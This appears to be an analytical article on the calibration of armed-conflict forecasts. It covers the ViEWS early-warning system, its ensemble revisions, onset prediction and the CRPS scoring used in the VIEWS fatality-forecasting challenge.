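| 2007–2009 | 50% | 63% | 3.0% |
| 2010–2018 | 30% | nearly 70% | 3.5% |
| 2010–2018 | 50% | 30% | 0.6% |

The model correctly predicted fewer conflicts in the later test but also produced fewer false alarms, so the table doesn't show that its ranking of countries got worse. The tests also differ in difficulty, because the earlier one used forecasts seven to nine years ahead, while the later one included forecasts for the next year.

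These rates measure only how well the predictions classify cases. If every prediction above 30% became 99% and every other prediction 1%, the rates at the 30% threshold would stay the same, but the probabilities would be badly wrong.

However, two thresholds and a base rate allow a rough calibration check. About 15% of countries had a conflict in 2009. If the same was true of 2010–2018, then 150 of every 1,000 country-years had a conflict and 850 did not. The model assigned probabilities between 30% and 50% to about 40% of the country-years with conflict (60) and 2.9% of those without (25). Conflict therefore occurred in about 71% of the country-years in that range (60 of 85). The same calculation for 2007–2009 gives 34%, which is within the predicted range.

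The published forecasts thus seem to have been much too low in this range. The observed rate would fall under 50% only if the base rate were below about 7%. The forecasts may have been too low because the model predicted a steady decline in conflict, from 15% of countries in 2009 to 7% in 2050. The calculation does not cover predictions below 30%, which most countries received.

In their full evaluation, *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) conclude that the forecasts were reasonably accurate. But the model did worse on minor conflicts than on major ones, and it failed to predict some important regional shifts. The original article had forecast a particularly strong decline in conflict in Western Asia and North Africa, but the model missed the wars that broke out in Libya and Syria in 2011. Hegre says in a University of Oslo article that these wars weakened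 the link between development and peace, and showed that the model also needed to include democratisation.

A well-calibrated model can still miss a war. The conflict researcher van der Maat points out that Syria's structural characteristics had made it just as prone to conflict 5, 10 or 20 years earlier. If its hazard had been 5% a year throughout, the chance of at least one war in 20 years would have been 64%, but the model would never have predicted war in any particular year. This fits Nygård and colleagues' finding that the model was better at predicting where wars would happen than when. Several unexpected wars in one region are stronger evidence of a problem, though they may share a single cause.

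Years without war are also weak evidence. The model gave the United States about a 10% probability of conflict in each year since 2010. If the years were independent, a country with that probability would have a 39% chance of no conflict in nine years. The chance is higher still because conflicts often last several years.

### The right average with too little spread

*ViEWS* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early-warning system that has published monthly forecasts for Africa since 2018. For each country and each of the next 36 months, the first version predicted the probability that state-based conflict, meaning fighting that involves a government, would kill at least one person. It made similar forecasts for other kinds of violence and for map cells about 55 km wide.

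The country forecasts were the unweighted average of an ensemble of 24 models. Some were random forests, which average many decision trees. The team fitted them to all the conflict months but only a sample of the peaceful ones, which inflates predicted probabilities unless corrected. To correct this, they rescaled each model's predictions so that the mean was close to the observed frequency of conflict in a separate calibration period.

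In a test on 2015–2017, the ensemble ranked country-months better than any simpler model in the comparison, with an AUC of 0.956 against 0.945 for the best of them. But its Brier score was worse, at 0.093, while simpler models that included conflict history scored between 0.064 and 0.069. Hegre and colleagues suggested that the ensemble made more high-probability predictions and that the Brier score penalized these excessively. That is unlikely, because high predictions improve a strictly proper score where they are correct.

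Their later diagnosis, in *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2021), was nearly the opposite. They reported that the ensemble's average prediction was close to the actual frequency of conflict, but that very few predictions were above 75% or below 5%. They attributed this to a few poor models that had the same weight as the good ones.

For example, suppose a quarter of country-months have a 90% probability of conflict and the rest have 4%, so the base rate is 25.5%. One model predicts these probabilities exactly, and another predicts 25.5% for every country-month.

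| | High-risk months | Other months | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good model | 90% | 4% | 0.051 |
| Uninformative model | 25.5% | 25.5% | 0.190 |
| Average of the two | 58% | 15% | 0.086 |

The averaged forecast has the right mean, so its calibration intercept is 0, and it ranks the months as well as the good model does. But its predictions are too close together, with a calibration slope of 2.6, and its Brier score is much worse. Rescaling each model to the right mean before averaging can't prevent this, because both already have it.

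Hegre and colleagues also wrote that the first ensemble overestimated the risk of continued conflict and underestimated the risk in peaceful countries. Predictions bunched too closely together usually have the opposite errors. Their examples are individual countries, such as Sudan, which had high predictions in months without conflict, and Eritrea, which had a conflict despite low predictions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast will produce some cases like these. Both diagnoses could be right if predictions were too high for countries whose fighting had recently stopped but too low for countries still at war. Separate decile plots for countries with and without recent conflict would help settle this.

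### What the 2020 revision changed

The revised system gives more weight to country models that predicted well in the calibration period. It also fits each model separately for each horizon from 1 to 36 months, because recent fighting matters more for next month and slow-moving factors such as political institutions matter more for later years. A new model of conflict history uses how many people died and how long ago, partly to lower predictions for countries where fighting has stopped. Another new model is fitted only to outbreaks, defined as the first month in two years with at least 25 deaths.

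The team also raised the threshold for counting a country as in conflict from one death a month to 25, so forecasts from the two systems are not directly comparable. To compare them, Hegre and colleagues built a version of the new ensemble for the one-death threshold and tested it on 2016–2018. The table also includes the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), another measure of ranking. Precision is the share of predicted conflicts that occur, and recall is the share of actual conflicts that the model predicts.

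| Type of violence | AUPR, old | AUPR, new | Brier, old | Brier, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-based conflict | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.097 | 0.075 |
| Conflict between non-state groups | 0.785 | 0.792 | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Violence against civilians | 0.783 | 0.801 | 0.115 | 0.084 |

The Brier scores fell by 22% to 27%, while the AUPR rose by 3% at most, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better-spread probabilities rather than better ranking. For state-based conflict, the most common prediction was now about 2% in months without conflict and 90% in months with it. The lower Brier score suggests that this wider spread was an improvement overall, although predictions that far apart could still be too extreme.

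The gain may be smaller on new data because the team designed the revision after studying the old ensemble's errors in 2016–2018, the same three years used for these scores. Forecasts published between July 2018 and December 2019 are a cleaner test, though they came from the old system. They ranked cases about as well as expected from the earlier tests.

Mistakes in recent data can also affect published forecasts. In late 2019, the predicted risk for Ghana rose because of a reporting error in the preliminary conflict data, which the data providers later corrected.

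### Onset is harder to predict

The scores above combine new and continuing conflicts. Most conflict months belong to conflicts already under way, so the model fitted to outbreaks scored poorly. But when Hegre and colleagues tested the models on onset alone, that model was the best at identifying the first month of a conflict.

*Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward 2013) reports the number of correct warnings and false alarms from a model of civil war onset at four thresholds. At a threshold of 10%, the model predicted 15 of 33 onsets and gave 256 false alarms. The differences between counts at neighbouring thresholds give the onset rate within each range of predictions.

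| Predicted probability | Cases | Onsets | Onset rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% to 10% | 258 | 6 | 2.3% |
| 10% to 30% | 242 | 12 | 5.0% |
| 30% to 50% | 27 | 1 | 3.7% |
| Above 50% | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Even if every prediction were at the bottom of its range, the model would have predicted about 46 onsets in these cases, but only 21 occurred, so the predictions were at least twice as high as they should have been. The other 12 onsets happened where the model had predicted less than 5%.

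Ward emphasises that about 95% of warnings at the 10% threshold were wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong in most of its warnings at such a low threshold, because a 10% risk usually doesn't lead to war. But it would have been right in at least 10% of the 271 warnings, or about 27, and only 15 were right.

### From conflict or peace to a number of deaths

A threshold of 25 deaths treats a month with 30 deaths the same as a month with 10,000. ViEWS therefore moved to predicting the number of deaths, as *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) describes. Some of its models still estimate a country's transition probabilities between peace, escalation, conflict and de-escalation, then predict deaths for each of these states.

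For country forecasts, the team fitted the models to 1990–2012 and used their predictions for 2013–2016 to set ensemble weights and calibration parameters. They then refitted the models to 1990–2016 and applied the same weights and parameters to forecasts for 2017–2020. For forecasts of the future, they use 2017–2020 as the calibration period. This method avoids calibrating models on the data used to fit them, but it assumes that the models will keep making the same kinds of errors as in the past few years.

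The average number of deaths is hard to calibrate because missing a few extreme months can make a model's average badly wrong. Between 1990 and 2020, about 8,700 country-months had state-based conflict, with a median of 28 deaths and a mean of 173. The deadliest 87 had more than 2,500 deaths each and together accounted for at least a seventh of the total.

Point forecasts also hide differences in risk. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, compare a 1% chance of 120 deaths with a 60% chance of one death. If the alternative is no deaths in both cases, the expected number is about 1 for each, but the first forecast warns of a much more serious event. (They give the mean as exactly 1.2 for both, though it is 0.6 for the second.)

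The thirteen teams in the challenge had to submit whole probability distributions as random draws, usually 1,000 for each country or map cell in each month. One entry, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), again used transitions between conflict states. The teams forecast July 2024 to June 2025 using data up to April 2024, and also made test forecasts for 2018–2023. The organisers planned to give the two periods about equal weight and to keep scoring the entries as new data on deaths appeared.

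### Scoring a distribution of deaths

The main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. Let F(x) be the predicted probability of at most x deaths and y the actual number. Because deaths are whole numbers, the score is

CRPS = Σ(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})², with x running over 0, 1, 2 and so on,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if there were at most x deaths and 0 otherwise. Each term is a Brier score for one threshold, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

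For example, a forecast with a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths scores 101 × 0.1² = 1.0 if nobody dies and 101 × 0.9² = 81.8 if 101 people do. A forecast with equal chances of 0 and 120 deaths scores 30 in either case. About 87% of country-months have no deaths. If the rest all had 101, the first forecast would have the better average score, 11.5 against 30. If the two outcomes were equally common, the second forecast would have the better average.

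The largest wars dominate the CRPS. Being wrong about whether anyone will die adds at most 1, while failing to predict a month with 5,000 deaths can add nearly 5,000. Two other measures reduce or complement this emphasis:

- The binned logarithmic score uses the predicted probability of the range that contains the actual number of deaths, such as 26–50 or 101–250. Adding one artificial draw to each range prevents infinite penalties.
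- The interval score adds the width of the 90% prediction interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. Narrow intervals score well only if they usually contain the outcome.

The organisers also scored simple benchmarks, with these averages for countries in 2018–2023.

| Benchmark forecast | CRPS | Log score | Interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 1.59 | 1,137 |
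| Latest month's deaths continue | 158.2 | 1.14 | 3,137 |
| Country's own past 12 months | 49.4 | 0.65 | 874 |
| Past months from any country | 56.2 | 1.14 | 1,101 |

The last benchmark gives every country the same distribution, drawn from 20 years of data for the whole world. Hegre and colleagues expect it to be well calibrated globally but very poor for individual countries, much like a model that always predicts the base rate. Its logarithmic score is 28% lower than that of predicting no deaths, but its CRPS is only 1% lower, so their claim that it does considerably better holds only for the logarithmic score.

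The forecast that assumes the latest month's deaths will continue did especially badly in 2023, with a CRPS of 679. Underpredicting deaths can't add more to the CRPS than the average number of deaths, which was about 54. Nearly all of the error must therefore have come from predicting far too many deaths, probably because very deadly fighting in late 2022 did not continue. Hegre and colleagues attribute the forecast's poor scores in 2021–2023 to new wars, but these would lead it to predict too few deaths, so they can't be the main reason for 2023.

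None of these scores measures calibration separately, but an analyst can check it directly using the submitted draws. The share of draws with at least 25 deaths is a predicted probability of conflict, which can be compared with outcomes using a decile plot and the calibration intercept and slope. Restricting the check to countries without recent fighting would test forecasts of onset. The check works less well for the safest countries because the number of draws is limited. If the model's probability of conflict is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 draws will reach 25 deaths. The predicted probability is then zero, which has no logit, and the calibration intercept and slope require one.
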